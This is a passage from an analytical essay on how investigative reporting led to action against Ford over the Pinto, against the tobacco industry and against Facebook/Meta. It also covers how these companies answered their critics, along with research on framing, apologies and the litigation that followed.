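He also attacked the regulator, NHTSA, calling it "weak-kneed" and "absurdly pro-industry" and accusing it of colluding with car makers. When the 1977 Pinto passed a government crash test in Arizona, he learned that the agency's car had come from a factory in Ontario, and suggested that Ford built its cars more carefully there because Canada's rules were stricter. He pointed out that the new standard would not apply to the more than two million Pintos already on the road, and predicted that 70 or more people would burn to death in them every year.

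NHTSA's count later showed that this prediction was much too high. But in August 1977 the agency had no count, and could get one only by investigating. Meanwhile, any new Pinto fire might bring reporters back to ask why the agency had turned down the 1974 petition.

### From the press conference to the recall

Dowie and Ralph Nader held a press conference in Washington on 10 August 1977, and the Center for Auto Safety resubmitted its petition the same day. Mother Jones had printed a coupon that readers could cut out and post to NHTSA. Accounts differ on when the agency responded. Some say 11 August, while Danley says it opened an inquiry on 15 August and closed it on 13 September. *1978* (2006), a chapter in an engineering ethics textbook, dates the start of the investigation to 13 September. The agency probably began with a quick inquiry and turned it into a full investigation in September.

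The sociologists Lee and Ermann argue that the publicity also affected how NHTSA tested the car. Its engineers drove a large, heavy car into the Pinto, with weights in the nose so that it would slide underneath. They filled the Pinto's tank with petrol and switched on the headlights to provide a possible spark. The normal rear-impact test used a barrier on wheels, and the tank was partly full of a fluid that would not burn. An interviewer later asked an agency engineer why Ford had to recall the Pinto when most small cars of the time would also have failed at 35 miles per hour. He replied that your friends getting away with shoplifting doesn't mean that you should.

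His answer makes sense if every car that failed was defective, but it also shows the drawback of a story that names only one culprit. Owners of other small cars with similar weaknesses got no recall, and nobody had written a famous article about their cars.

The results were still bad for Ford. In one test, at about 30 miles per hour, a 1976 Pinto lost all its fuel in under a minute. NHTSA concluded in May 1978 that a Pinto could catch fire when a full-size car hit it at a closing speed of 30 to 35 miles per hour. It also cited the lawsuits against Ford as evidence of the hazard, although lawyers' cases had not persuaded the agency in 1974.

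NHTSA scheduled a public hearing for June. Such hearings were rare, and companies had reason to avoid them. Firestone planned to fight a tyre recall in 2001, then decided that a hearing would harm its reputation more than a recall would. Ford announced the Pinto recall on 9 June, days before the agency was due to issue a formal order. Two days later, CBS's *60 Minutes* broadcast a report on car safety that covered the Pinto.

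*PE10-031 Docket Submission* (Ditlow, 2011) helped put Ford's formal recall report in the public record. Clarence Ditlow, who ran the Center for Auto Safety, sent the report back to NHTSA, whose website did not have it, to support a petition about Jeeps. In the report, Ford repeated that it disagreed with the agency about the risk. In a bulletin to dealers, Ford gave a different reason for moving quickly, saying that bad publicity had worried customers.

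Ford estimated the cost of the recall at $20 million after tax, or roughly $13 a car. Dealers did not get the parts until September. The Center for Auto Safety says six people died in Pinto fires after rear impacts in the meantime, including the three Ulrich girls, whose deaths led to the Indiana prosecution.

### What had changed since 1974

| | April 1974 | August 1977 |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence of harm | Lawyers' reports on seven people | More crashes, more lawsuits, a national accident database |
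| Ford's crash tests | Not public | Described in a magazine |
| Federal rear-impact rule | Issued, not yet in force | In force for 1977 models |
| Affordable fix | Tested, not on sale | Standard on the 1977 Pinto |
| Head of NHTSA | A Nixon appointee | Joan Claybrook, a former colleague of Nader |
| Publicity | Little | Article, press conference, coupon |

Any of these might have helped. The new rule gave NHTSA's engineers a benchmark, and Ford showed with the 1977 Pinto that it could meet the rule with a plastic shield. Ford told owners in a letter that the recall parts did much the same job as the ones it had developed for the newer cars. So NHTSA could ask for a remedy that already existed, which is much easier than ordering a company to invent one.

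NHTSA also had its own reasons to want a defect case. The courts had made it hard for the agency to regulate by setting standards, but were very reluctant to overturn its recalls. In *The Struggle for Auto Safety* (1990), Jerry Mashaw and David Harfst criticised the agency for relying on recalls instead of standards, and called this period a "heyday" for recalls.

The strongest alternative explanation is that Claybrook acted on her own initiative. She had run Congress Watch, Nader's lobbying group, before President Carter appointed her in 1977, and she might well have reopened the Pinto file in her own time. But she had been in office since the spring, and the inquiry began only after the press conference, so it is reasonable to credit the article with the timing. It is harder to say whether there would have been a recall without the article, since the petition, the lawsuits and a sympathetic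 administrator would still have been there. The Center for Auto Safety also credits the Grimshaw verdict with starting the investigation, but the jury did not decide that case until February 1978, so the verdict can only have influenced the finding in May.

In 1980 much the same alliance tried again. Nader, the Center and Mother Jones called for the largest recall in history because critics said Ford's automatic transmissions could slip from park into reverse. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Massive recall of Ford cars asked by Nader, others*, the magazine claimed that Ford had known of the problem as early as 1971 and could have fixed it then for no more than 3 cents a car. Claybrook still ran NHTSA, but this time the government settled for warning stickers, which Ford agreed to mail to the owners of more than 20 million vehicles. Mother Jones had again accused Ford of knowing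 about a defect and published a tiny price for the fix, so those two elements were not enough to win a recall. One reason was probably that recalling so many cars would have cost Ford far more than the Pinto recall did.

### Tobacco in 1994

On 25 February 1994 David Kessler, the head of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), wrote to an anti-smoking coalition that his agency might be able to regulate cigarettes as drugs. Three days later ABC's programme *Day One* accused tobacco companies of "spiking" cigarettes with nicotine. Kessler testified to Henry Waxman's subcommittee in March, and on 14 April seven tobacco chief executives told the subcommittee under oath that they did not believe nicotine was addictive.

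So ABC's broadcast made nicotine national news just as an official and a committee chairman were ready to use the attention, but it did not give the regulator the idea. The story's content also mattered. Under American law, a product can count as a drug if its maker intends it to affect the body, so a report that the companies controlled the nicotine helped Kessler in a way that a report that cigarettes are deadly would not have. Addison Yeaman's remark about selling nicotine, from the Brown and Williamson papers that the *New York Times* began writing about in May, was the same kind of evidence. The FDA issued its tobacco rules in 1996, but the Supreme Court struck them down in 2000, ruling that Congress had not given the agency the power to issue them.

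Philip Morris sued ABC for $10 billion in March 1994 after the network accused it of "spiking" cigarettes with nicotine. In August 1995 ABC apologised on air for saying that the company added significant amounts of nicotine from outside sources, and agreed to pay the legal costs of Philip Morris and R.J. Reynolds. The reporter and the producer refused to sign the settlement. The broader claim, that companies controlled how much nicotine smokers got, held up much better. As with Dowie's 500 deaths, one overstated detail gave the company a point it could win.

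CBS was more cautious a few weeks later. Jeffrey Wigand had recorded an interview for *60 Minutes* that summer, and the network's lawyers advised against showing it. They mainly feared that Brown and Williamson would sue CBS for persuading Wigand to break his confidentiality agreement. A broadcaster can defeat a libel claim by proving the story true, but truth would not have been a defence to this claim, and true secrets might even have raised the damages. CBS had also paid Wigand for earlier work and promised to cover his costs if the company sued him for libel.

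Nobody had sued CBS over the interview. But the network was being sold to Westinghouse, and the family of its chairman, Laurence Tisch, controlled the cigarette maker Lorillard. Critics suspected that these interests had influenced the decision to hold back the interview, which CBS denied. On 12 November 1995, *60 Minutes* ran the story without the interview, and Mike Wallace told viewers that the network had held it back. The *Wall Street Journal* published Wigand's testimony from Mississippi's lawsuit on 26 January 1996. CBS had much less to fear from a lawsuit now that the same claims were in a court transcript, and it broadcast the interview nine days later.

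The delay kept Wigand from CBS's viewers for several months, but it had less effect on officials. He had already advised the FDA, and he testified in Mississippi's lawsuit on 29 November, less than three weeks after the programme ran without him.

Reporters also influence which version of a problem officials try to solve. Lima and Siegel (1999), in *The Tobacco Settlement*, analysed the *Washington Post*'s coverage of the national settlement that Congress debated in 1997 and 1998. They found that the newspaper most often presented the legislation as an answer to youth smoking. That was the campaigners' most persuasive theme, but it drew attention away from adults who were already ill.

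### The Facebook Files as a series

The *Journal* spread its reporting on Frances Haugen's documents across a series rather than one long article. It published five stories on consecutive days, starting on 13 September 2021. They covered Facebook's special treatment of celebrities, Instagram's effect on teenage girls, a ranking change that rewarded anger, the use of Facebook by drug cartels and human traffickers, and vaccines. More stories followed later that month.

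A series suits a story with many harms because each article can cover one subject and one culprit. It also lets officials choose which harms to act on. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Marsha Blackburn announced an inquiry into Instagram and teenagers on the day the article on that subject appeared, without having to take a position on vaccines. Facebook had to answer a new charge every day, often before it had answered the last one.

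In October Haugen's advisers gave 17 American news organisations access to the copies her lawyers had prepared for Congress, with an agreed publication date. European outlets also had access. One newsroom could not get through tens of thousands of pages quickly, and Haugen wanted more attention to countries outside the United States. The arrangement also let the *Journal*'s competitors read its evidence for themselves, which Dowie's readers could not easily do with his.

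But the new stories came out all at once and covered many subjects, including ethnic violence in Ethiopia, hate speech in India and the attack on the US Capitol. Reporters publishing on the same date each needed their own story, so they had little reason to repeat a single charge. Coverage rose sharply, but Congress kept talking mostly about children, as it had since September. The consortium probably did more to inform the public about Facebook than to change what officials did about it.

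### What the reporters depended on

Reporters started few of these stories from scratch. The Center for Auto Safety had been collecting material on the Pinto for three years before Dowie used its files. Plaintiffs' lawyers had the crash tests because they could demand them in court, and publicity shortly before a trial helped their side. Such sources give a reporter good documents with little work, but they are the documents that one side wants people to see.

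Editors then have to accept the legal risk, which more than 30 book publishers had refused to do with the Brown and Williamson papers. In 2001 the Supreme Court ruled that a radio station was not liable for broadcasting an illegally recorded phone call on a matter of public concern, because it had played no part in the recording. The ruling helps a news outlet that receives leaked papers, but does much less for one that pays an insider or encourages him to break a contract, the position CBS feared it was in.

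### How often reporting leads to action

In *Media and Agenda Setting* (1983), Fay Lomax Cook and colleagues tested the popular theory that an exposé angers the public, which then pushes officials. NBC had told them in advance about a report on fraud in home health care, so they asked a random selection of people to watch it and others to watch something else, and interviewed both groups before and after. They also interviewed officials and interest-group leaders. Viewers and officials came to see the problem as more important, though the interest-group leaders did not. But the official response came mainly from co-operation between NBC's journalists and the staff of a Senate subcommittee, who had planned hearings before the broadcast.

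David Protess and colleagues (1991) brought that study together with five others in *The Journalism of Outrage*. They found that officials sometimes acted when public opinion had barely moved, and that journalists and officials had often worked together before publication. They also warned that many responses are symbolic, such as an announcement or hearing that leads to no reform. The order of events in the Pinto case fits these findings better than it fits the popular theory. NHTSA opened its inquiry too soon for public anger to have built up, and probably before many of the coupons had arrived.

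Six investigations are a small sample. In *Democracy's Detectives* (2016), James Hamilton studied thousands of entries to an American investigative reporting award. The entrants reported official inquiries, hearings and resignations more often than new laws. But newspapers enter their best work and describe its effects themselves, so the success rate across all investigations must be lower.

Economists have found better comparisons. Alexander Dyck, Natalya Volchkova and Luigi Zingales (2008) studied Russian companies that had abused their shareholders between 1999 and 2002. An investment fund, Hermitage, was feeding such stories to reporters. It lobbied hardest about companies whose shares it already owned, so the researchers could look at coverage that depended on the fund's holdings and not on how bad the abuse was. Coverage in the British and American press made it more likely that the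 company or an official would reverse the abuse. Like the Center for Auto Safety, Hermitage held the files and chose which reporters to call. It also had a great deal of money at stake.

Reporters may also affect companies they never write about. Jonas Heese, Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos and Caspar David Peter (2022) compared company sites in places where a local newspaper had closed with sites elsewhere. After a closure, federal penalties against those companies rose by about 15%. Companies apparently behaved worse when they had less reason to expect a reporter to investigate them, and federal agencies still caught some of them without reporters' help.

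## How companies answer their critics

Once the evidence is in print, the company has to say something about it. Most of what companies say at that stage comes down to five replies, and each has an honest version:

- "You have quoted it out of context." The honest version supplies the missing context, as Ford's defenders did when they pointed out that the famous table was about rollovers.
- "We met the standard." Regulators had considered the danger and set a limit. If a company can keep to the limit and still face punishment, no company can know in advance what it may sell.
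- "Everyone did it." If every rival built the product the same way, the complaint is really about the industry, and it is arbitrary to punish one firm.
- "The public knew." Adults may take risks they understand, and a seller who hid nothing has not wronged them.
- "We have changed." The people responsible have gone and the product is safer, so more punishment would fall on those who fixed it.

Some of these replies contradict each other. Tobacco companies argued in court that smokers had always known cigarettes were dangerous, while telling the public that nobody had proved it. Such contradictions do a company little damage as long as different people hear each reply.

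### Ford before a criminal jury

Ford mainly argued that it had met the federal standard and that its rivals' cars were similar. These arguments did little to help the company in the newspapers, which mostly portrayed it as unrepentant. They also did little to help in civil suits, which Ford fought while General Motors, according to Ralph Nader, settled its own. They worked much better in the criminal trial over the deaths of the three Ulrich girls.

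Indiana prosecutor Michael Cosentino charged Ford with reckless homicide. Ford failed to get the indictment thrown out, but it persuaded the court to move the trial about fifty miles to the small town of Winamac because of local feeling. Ford faced a maximum fine of $30,000. Cosentino had a budget of roughly $20,000 and some volunteer lawyers, while estimates of Ford's spending run to $1 million or more. In *Ford Pinto Case and Beyond*, Cullen, Maakestad and Cavender (1984) treat the case as an example of the power a large company can use to avoid conviction.

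Two legal points narrowed the case against Ford. The relevant part of Indiana's homicide law had taken effect only on 1 July 1978, and the girls died on 10 August. The prosecution therefore had to focus on whether Ford had recklessly failed to warn owners or repair their cars during those 41 days. Ford had announced its recall in June, so it could tell the jurors that it was already fixing the problem. The judge also excluded Ford's crash tests of Pintos built before 1973, because the 1973 car had a different design. As a result, the jurors did not see the best evidence that Ford had known about the weakness. The law professor Richard Epstein defends Ford on nearly every point in *Is Pinto a Criminal?* but calls the exclusion a "major, if questionable, victory" for the company.

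Ford's lawyer, James Neal, argued that the Pinto's tank placement was common in the industry. Byron Bloch, a professional expert witness, testified that the tank was too close to the bumper and surrounded by sharp metal. Neal replied that well over 90% of standard American cars had the tank in the same place, including all 55 million from General Motors. Harold MacDonald, the Pinto's chief engineer, testified that it was most important to keep the tank as far as possible from the passengers. He also told the jury that his father had died in a Ford Model A. But a tank in the same place can be better protected, and the Chevrolet Vega had passed fuel-leak tests that the Pinto failed.

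The speed of the crash mattered even more. The prosecution claimed that the van was going only about 15 miles per hour faster than the Pinto, a difference the fuel tank should have withstood. Ford found a hospital orderly, Levi Woodard, who had talked to Judy Ulrich before she died. He testified that she said the car had stopped so the girls could pick up their gas cap. If so, the difference was the van's entire speed, and Ford could argue that no small change to the tank would have saved the girls. The testimony also shifted some of the blame to Robert Duggar, the van's driver, and to the girls. The jury acquitted Ford in March 1980 after several days of deliberation.

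Epstein argued that Cosentino should never have brought the case. A civil court asks whether a car was reasonably safe, but a criminal conviction requires a guilty state of mind. In his view, that meant proving that Ford's own people believed the design was unreasonably dangerous and sold it anyway. Courts in civil cases were telling manufacturers to balance the cost of a precaution against the harm it would prevent. Ford had done that, so Epstein thought it perverse to treat the calculation as evidence of a crime, even if Ford got it wrong. He added that by the prosecution's logic, the federal officials who set the fuel-tank standard were equally guilty, since they had also traded lives against cost.

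Epstein is persuasive about the calculation, but he uses $10 a car for 20 million cars, or $200 million. That is about 45% more than the cost in Ford's own paper, which dealt with rollovers anyway. Because his test depends on what a company believed, it also favours one whose engineers learn not to ask awkward questions. Epstein allowed that refusing to test a car out of indifference would be reckless. Ford did test the Pinto but passed over fixes that worked, and it is hard to say whether that was a good-faith judgement. His comparison with federal officials is weaker, because Ford had its own test results and made money on each car.

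The lawyer and management professor William Maakestad (1987), in *Redefining Corporate Crime*, thought the prosecution mattered even though it failed, because it showed that a state could try a company for homicide over a dangerous product. By 1987, he wrote, more such cases were pending in state courts than had ever gone to trial. He saw criminal charges as a supplement to civil suits and regulation, for conduct so bad that a company should not be able to pay for it as a business cost. His best example was Film Recovery Systems, an Illinois firm, where a judge found three executives guilty of murder in 1985 after a worker died of cyanide poisoning, but an appeals court overturned the verdicts in 1990. Two of the other prosecutions he listed had already failed, and in a third, over the deaths of three actors on a film set, the jury acquitted everyone. Critics could now get companies charged,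 which brought publicity, but convictions remained rare.

### From denial to choice

On 14 April 1994 Representative Ron Wyden asked the heads of seven tobacco companies whether they believed nicotine was addictive. Each swore that he did not. When James Johnston of R.J. Reynolds compared the risks of cigarettes with those of foods such as Twinkies, Henry Waxman, the chairman, replied that cigarettes, unlike those foods, caused death.

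The executives' denial was an unnecessary risk if the aim was to persuade smokers, most of whom knew from experience that quitting was hard, but the companies had a legal reason for it. In 1980 a staff member at the industry's Tobacco Institute reported that the companies' lawyers had warned that addiction was the most powerful weapon a smoker's lawyer could have. "We can't defend continued smoking as 'free choice' if the person was 'addicted'," he wrote. The denial therefore protected the free-choice argument, which had won the companies hundreds of cases. After the Brown and Williamson papers came out three weeks after the denial, pictures of the seven executives with their right hands raised became the critics' best illustration of what the papers showed.

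The Justice Department investigated the executives for perjury but charged none of them. They had testified only about what they believed, and it is very hard to prove that someone did not hold a belief. Their cautious wording protected them from prosecution but did not help their reputation.

By the late 1990s, denying that smoking causes cancer had become too expensive for tobacco companies. Liggett, a small company that wanted out of the lawsuits, admitted in a 1997 settlement that smoking causes cancer and that nicotine is addictive. In October 1999, Philip Morris acknowledged the medical consensus on its website. The companies could still argue that smokers had known the risks and chosen to take them, and good evidence supports that argument. In June 1954, 90% of Americans told Gallup they had heard smoking might cause lung cancer, and cigarette packs had carried a warning since 1966.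 The economist Kip Viscusi found that people overestimated the danger. They thought about 43 in 100 smokers would get lung cancer, and smokers thought 37 would, while Viscusi estimated the true figure at 5 to 10.

The psychologist Paul Slovic objected that whether smokers knew the danger was the wrong question. A 15-year-old can know that smoking kills and still expect to stop in time. She underestimates how hard it will be to quit, a difficulty the companies had denied under oath. The companies were also badly placed to say that everybody knew about the danger, because they had spent forty years telling people it was unproven.

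The old denials may also have limited how the companies marketed alternatives to the ordinary cigarette. The companies had worked on such products since the 1960s but rarely advertised them as safer. One possible reason, according to *Heated tobacco products*, a public health article, is that doing so would have amounted to admitting that cigarettes were dangerous.

### Project Sunrise

In 1995, before it had given up its previous response to critics, Philip Morris began planning a new one called Project Sunrise, which was meant to run until 2006. Its planners wanted to restore the company's standing and keep smoking socially acceptable. A presentation that year suggested that losing that acceptance might be the company's biggest challenge. One planning paper concluded that anti-smoking groups got their strength from their funding, credibility and unity, and the planners set out to weaken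 all three.

TobaccoTactics' *Project Sunrise*, a page on a website that monitors the industry, gives the main steps from a plan that Joshua Slavitt, a policy director, wrote in January 1996:

- Collect information on the groups, their leaders and their money.
- Build relationships with "moderate" groups, so that the others look like extremists.
- Reduce the groups' funding, partly by publicising alleged misuse of public money.
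- Attack the credibility of the groups, and especially of their leaders.

Slavitt suggested that Philip Morris build relationships with anti-smoking groups by offering to work with them on laws to stop shops selling cigarettes to children. If a group accepted, the company could advertise the partnership. If it refused, the company could ask why people who claimed to care about children had turned down help, and suggest that they really wanted to ban smoking. Either answer would also start an argument among the critics. An insincere offer would have had the same terms as a sincere one, so critics could not tell from the terms whether the company meant it. The same difficulty arises when AI companies endorse calls to slow down.

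Philip Morris carried out some of this. In 1998 it offered to help pay for an anti-smoking programme run by 4-H, a large American youth organisation. The national office accepted, but many state and local clubs refused the money after anti-smoking groups objected. A company presentation the next year recommended approaching local groups first, because critics would find that harder to detect. There is much less evidence that the company managed to cut anyone's funding, and none of the opinion articles it seems to have drafted against its critics has been found in print.

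The company's reputation improved anyway. In its own polls, the share of Americans with a favourable impression of it rose from 23% in 1999 to 39% in 2000, and from 19% to 45% among people aged 18 to 34. But the company was also publicising its charity work at the time, had settled with the states and had just accepted the science on its website, so nobody can say how much of the rise was due to Sunrise. The papers that mention the project by name stop in 2000, but the plan may have continued, because staff knew after the 1998 settlement that outsiders might read what they wrote.

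Other efforts to look reformed went less well, or helped the company more than smokers. *Making Big Tobacco Give In* (Wander and Malone, 2006) examines a shareholder campaign to get health warnings onto the cigarettes Philip Morris sold abroad. The company refused, then printed labels voluntarily. According to a summary by California Healthline, it gained politically, but the labels did little to deter smokers and some were unreadable. Philip Morris also started QuitAssist, an online programme to help people stop smoking. *The Big Why* (McDaniel and Malone, 2012), a history of the company's wider effort to find a social purpose, calls that effort a "failed search" in its title.

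Critics disagreed about whether to work with the company. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids reportedly negotiated with Philip Morris over a bill to let the FDA regulate tobacco, and Congress passed a later version in 2009. PR Watch, in *The Untold Story of How & Why Philip Morris is Pushing*, complained that the proposed rules gave the company most of what it wanted. PR Watch campaigns against corporate public relations, so this is one side's view, and the law did give the FDA the power that the Supreme Court had said it lacked. When a foundation funded by Philip Morris International proposed working with the World Health Organization in 2019, the WHO's director-general refused and urged governments to do the same, as *Public health round-up* reported. Critics who refuse to work with a company avoid being used by it, but they also lose any worthwhile concessions.

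### What Facebook said about Haugen

Facebook had already objected that reporters misread its Instagram slides. After Frances Haugen testified on 5 October 2021, the company had to answer the broader charge that it put profit ahead of its users' safety.

Lena Pietsch, Facebook's director of policy communications, first replied by pointing out that Haugen had worked there for less than two years, had managed nobody and had never attended a decision-making meeting with top executives. This was a fair reason to doubt Haugen's explanations of why executives acted as they did, but it had no bearing on research that other employees had written.

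Mark Zuckerberg answered the same night in a 1,300-word post. He asked why Facebook would have built such a large research programme if it wanted to ignore research. Quartz noted that he made much of his case through questions like this. His argument shows that the company wanted the research, but the critics were complaining about what it did with the findings. He did have a point about incentives, since a firm that never studies its users has no internal research that can be leaked.

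Zuckerberg also called it illogical to say that Facebook pushed content that made people angry, because advertisers did not want their ads next to it. The Guardian's *Mark Zuckerberg hits back at Facebook whistleblower claims* quotes this argument at length. Advertisers do dislike appearing beside hate speech, but the girls in the Instagram research felt worse after looking at ordinary photographs of other people, which advertisers don't mind. KTVZ's *Fact-checking Zuckerberg’s statement defending company* notes that, on teenagers, he quoted an earlier company statement about the research.

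Facebook sometimes denied a stronger charge than its critics had made. "To suggest we encourage bad content and do nothing is just not true," Pietsch told *60 Minutes*, in a statement CBS News published as *Facebook's response to 60 Minutes' report, "The Facebook Whistleblower"*. Facebook could easily disprove that it did nothing, since it employed thousands of people to review posts, but Haugen had accused it of doing too little when safety conflicted with growth.

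Three weeks later, Zuckerberg complained to investors that critics were using the documents selectively, and he presented Apple as the industry's real villain, according to *Facebook CEO Mark Zuckerberg strikes back at media coverage and Apple* (Vanian, 2021). If Haugen's selection was unfair, Facebook had all the documents and could have released more than the two presentations it published.

Facebook's only real concession was pausing work on Instagram for children. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, announced the pause on 27 September 2021 and said the company would consult parents and experts. He said he still thought the product was a good idea and that critics were wrong to read the pause as an admission. Facebook gave up little, because the product did not exist yet, and the pause removed an easy target for senators before the hearings. The inquiry continued, however. On 20 October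 Blumenthal (2021) wrote to Zuckerberg asking him to take part in a hearing on Instagram and children, and Mosseri testified in December. Of Facebook's replies to its critics, the facts about Haugen's role and the limits of the research held up best, while the claim that the company did not put profit first was too general to check.

### Experiments on competing frames

Critics and companies both want to know whether the side that speaks last prevails. The political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman have run the best-known experiments on this. In "Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies" (2007), adults and students read arguments about a plan to limit urban growth and an extremist group's wish to hold a rally. Some read one side and others read both, in different mixes of arguments that earlier participants had judged strong or weak. Reading both sides reduced an argument's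 effect but did not remove it. A strong argument influenced people more than a weak one they had read repeatedly.

"Dynamic Public Opinion" (2010) varied the time between opposing messages. When people read both in one sitting, the messages roughly cancelled out. When days or weeks separated the messages, most people sided with the later one because the effect of the earlier one had faded.

The gap matters because the critic's effect can fade before the company replies. Suppose a critic's message moves people one point against a company on a seven-point scale, and the company's reply moves them one point back. If they hear both on the same day, they end up where they started. If two-thirds of the critic's effect has faded before the company replies, only a third of a point remains, so the reply leaves them two-thirds of a point more favourable to the company than they were before the scandal.

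However, when Chong and Druckman told some participants to judge, as they read, how far each statement raised or lowered their support, those participants formed an opinion at once and mostly kept it when the other side replied. Chong and Druckman also found, in "Counterframing Effects" (2013), that a late reply moves people with weak opinions much more than people with strong ones.

Druckman, Jordan Fein and Thomas Leeper (2012) also let some participants choose their own articles on health care policy between sessions, whereas in most such studies participants read only what the researchers give them. Those who could choose looked for material that agreed with the first frame they had seen, rejected the later one, and ended up holding their opinions about as firmly as people who had read the first frame several times.

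These experiments were about policies, and no participant had to decide whether a company was to blame. They still suggest that critics should expect casual readers to return to their earlier views once coverage stops, which would fit Philip Morris's recovery in the polls. Reporters, regulators and committed campaigners are more like the participants who formed judgments as they read or chose their own articles. A company that replies late may therefore win back the general public without changing the minds of the officials it deals with.

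### Denial or apology

In "Removing the Shadow of Suspicion" (2004), Peter Kim and colleagues compared apologies with denials. Participants watched a job interview in which an accountant faced an accusation about a tax return she had filed in an earlier job. In some versions she had not known the rules, and in others she had broken them on purpose. An apology restored more trust than a denial when the fault was incompetence, but less when it was dishonesty. If evidence of guilt came out later, though, people who had apologised fared better than those who had denied it.

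This describes a job applicant, but it also fits the companies' behaviour well. A firm accused of knowing about a danger faces a charge of dishonesty, so denial is tempting. Denial works only if no document surfaces to contradict it. Managers who know what is in the files could judge that risk, but the person drafting the statement often hasn't seen them. It is safer to tell the inadvertent story, admitting a mistake but denying any intent.

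Research on company crises gives less reason to favor a full apology. Niraj Dawar and Madan Pillutla (2000) found that consumers interpreted the same response to a dangerous product differently, depending on what they already expected of the company. Timothy Coombs and Sherry Holladay (2008) found that an apology protected a company's reputation no better than sympathy or compensation. Participants in such studies read about an accident that had not hurt them, and actual victims may want more.

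Jennifer Robbennolt (2003) asked 145 people to imagine that a cyclist had injured them and offered a settlement. With no apology, 52% said they would probably or definitely accept. When the cyclist took responsibility, 73% did. When he only said he was sorry they were hurt, 35% did, though the groups were so small that the drop from 52% could be chance.

Companies often express sympathy without admitting fault, the kind of apology that did worst, and the law partly explains why. California, for example, keeps expressions of sympathy after an accident out of evidence in civil suits but allows statements of fault. A company lawyer will therefore usually approve "we are sorry for your loss" and strike out "we caused it". American courts also generally bar plaintiffs from using a later repair as proof of negligence, so fixing a product carries less legal risk than admitting that it needed fixing.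 Ford recalled the Pinto without making that admission.

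## Similar evidence, different outcomes

The Pinto's critics had internal documents, an insider, a burned child and a magazine article, and they got a recall. We can't tell from successful cases alone whether those four things produced the recall, because critics who lost may have had them too. A fairer approach is to compare cases in which critics held similar evidence but got different results, and look for what else differed.

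### Tobacco before and after 1994

Rose Cipollone's lawyers had internal industry papers six years before Merrell Williams's copies reached Congress. The trial judge, H. Lee Sarokin, thought the evidence was strong enough for jurors to find a conspiracy "vast in its scope, devious in its purpose and devastating in its results". But the jurors rejected the fraud and conspiracy claims and put 80% of the blame on Cipollone.

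New Jersey law also worked against her, because it barred plaintiffs who were mostly at fault from recovering damages. Florida, where Grady Carter won in 1996, only reduced their damages by their share of the fault. If the Newark jurors had valued her injuries at $1 million, their finding that she was 80% at fault would have left her with $200,000 in Florida and nothing in New Jersey. The science of addiction was also newer at the time of her trial. The Surgeon General's report that called nicotine addictive came out in May 1988, a month before the verdict.

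In 1992 the US Supreme Court ruled in her case that federal labelling law barred claims that cigarette advertising after 1969 should have carried better warnings, but that smokers could still sue for fraud and conspiracy. After that, smokers' lawyers had good reason to focus on proving deceit, and internal company papers are the natural evidence of it.

Even so, plaintiffs still lost some cases after the papers came out in 1994. Two weeks after the Jacksonville jury found for Carter, a jury in Indianapolis found for the companies in a suit over another smoker's death from lung cancer. In May 1997 Carter's lawyer, Norwood Wilner, tried another case in Jacksonville, for the family of Jean Connor, who had died of lung cancer at 49, and lost to R.J. Reynolds. Most of the secret papers then in circulation belonged to Brown and Williamson, the defendant in Carter's case, so Connor's jurors may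 have questioned their relevance to Reynolds, or the two juries may simply have differed.

By 1999 lawyers could read Philip Morris's papers too. That February a San Francisco jury awarded $51.5 million to Patricia Henley, a smoker with lung cancer, and in March a Portland, Oregon, jury awarded about $80 million to the widow of Jesse Williams, a janitor. Courts cut Henley's award to $10.5 million. Philip Morris fought the Williams award until 2009 and lost.

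Florida has the largest set of comparable trials. In 2006 its Supreme Court refused to restore a $145 billion award to a class of smokers, but it let members of the class sue individually and rely on the jury's main findings that smoking causes disease, that nicotine is addictive and that the companies had hidden what they knew. Thousands sued, and they have won most of the cases that reached a verdict. Their lawyers no longer had to prove the companies' conduct from scratch, so the trials were mostly about whether a particular smoker was addicted and how much she was to blame. Cipollone's lawyers would have been in roughly that position if they had not had to prove deceit themselves.

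The lawyers' funding also changed before the Brown and Williamson papers came out. In March 1994 a group of about 60 law firms that had each promised $100,000 a year filed a national class action for addicted smokers. Mississippi's lawyers had been planning their suit since 1993. So these lawyers did not start because of the papers, though the papers may well have contributed to the companies' decision to settle.

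The papers helped the critics much less in Congress. On 17 June 1998, eight weeks after a House committee had put 39,000 disputed documents on the internet, Senator John McCain's tobacco bill fell three votes short of the 60 it needed to go forward. The industry had spent around $40 million on advertising attacking the bill, largely as a tax increase. Five months later the companies settled with 46 states.

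### Facebook in Congress

Facebook's critics have had a similar experience. The Kids Online Safety Act, a children's safety bill that the House let die in 2024, came back in the next Congress. In June 2026 the House passed its own package by 266 votes to 117, according to Biometric Update's *KOSA stalls in Senate as age assurance moves into online safety debate*. The House version left out the Senate bill's "duty of care", which would require platforms to take reasonable care to design features that prevent or reduce certain harms to minors. The Senate sponsors, Richard Blumenthal and Marsha Blackburn, said they would not support a bill without it.

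On 30 September Senator Rand Paul blocked an attempt to pass the Senate bill without a vote. He argued that the duty of care would push platforms to restrict lawful speech to avoid being sued. The American Civil Liberties Union opposes both bills on free-speech grounds. Biometric Update's *45 attorneys general back KOSA as age verification question remains open* reports that the attorneys general wrote to congressional leaders on 3 November in support of the Senate version. Five years after Frances Haugen testified, Congress had enacted neither bill. States that passed their own laws have often lost in court over free speech, according to Roll Call's *Kids online safety push faces First Amendment hurdles* (2026).

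Hardly anyone in these debates defended what Instagram had done to teenagers. The critics had largely won the argument over what the problem was, what caused it and how to judge it, but they had not won agreement on how to fix it.

### Facebook in court

States did better with consumer laws they already had. A bipartisan group of attorneys general began investigating after the *Wall Street Journal*'s 2021 reports, and 29 states sued in 2023, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Meta to pay $17 billion, overhaul Facebook and Instagram* (2026). Individual families and school districts sued as well. The main results of 2026, up to early November, were these:

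| Case | Result | Basis of the sum | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaley, a 20-year-old woman, against Meta and YouTube, Los Angeles | $6m, of which Meta owes $4.2m | Harm to one person, plus an equal sum as punishment | Both companies are appealing |
| New Mexico, child safety | $375m from a jury, $567m from a judge | 75,000 violations at $5,000 each, then the cost of treatment and prevention | Meta says it will appeal |
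| State attorneys general, Oakland | Up to $17bn over ten years, and product changes | Negotiation in the second week of trial | Settled |
| New Mexico, privacy | $25bn | 43.9m violations at $5,000 each, which the judge cut by almost nine-tenths | Meta says it will appeal |

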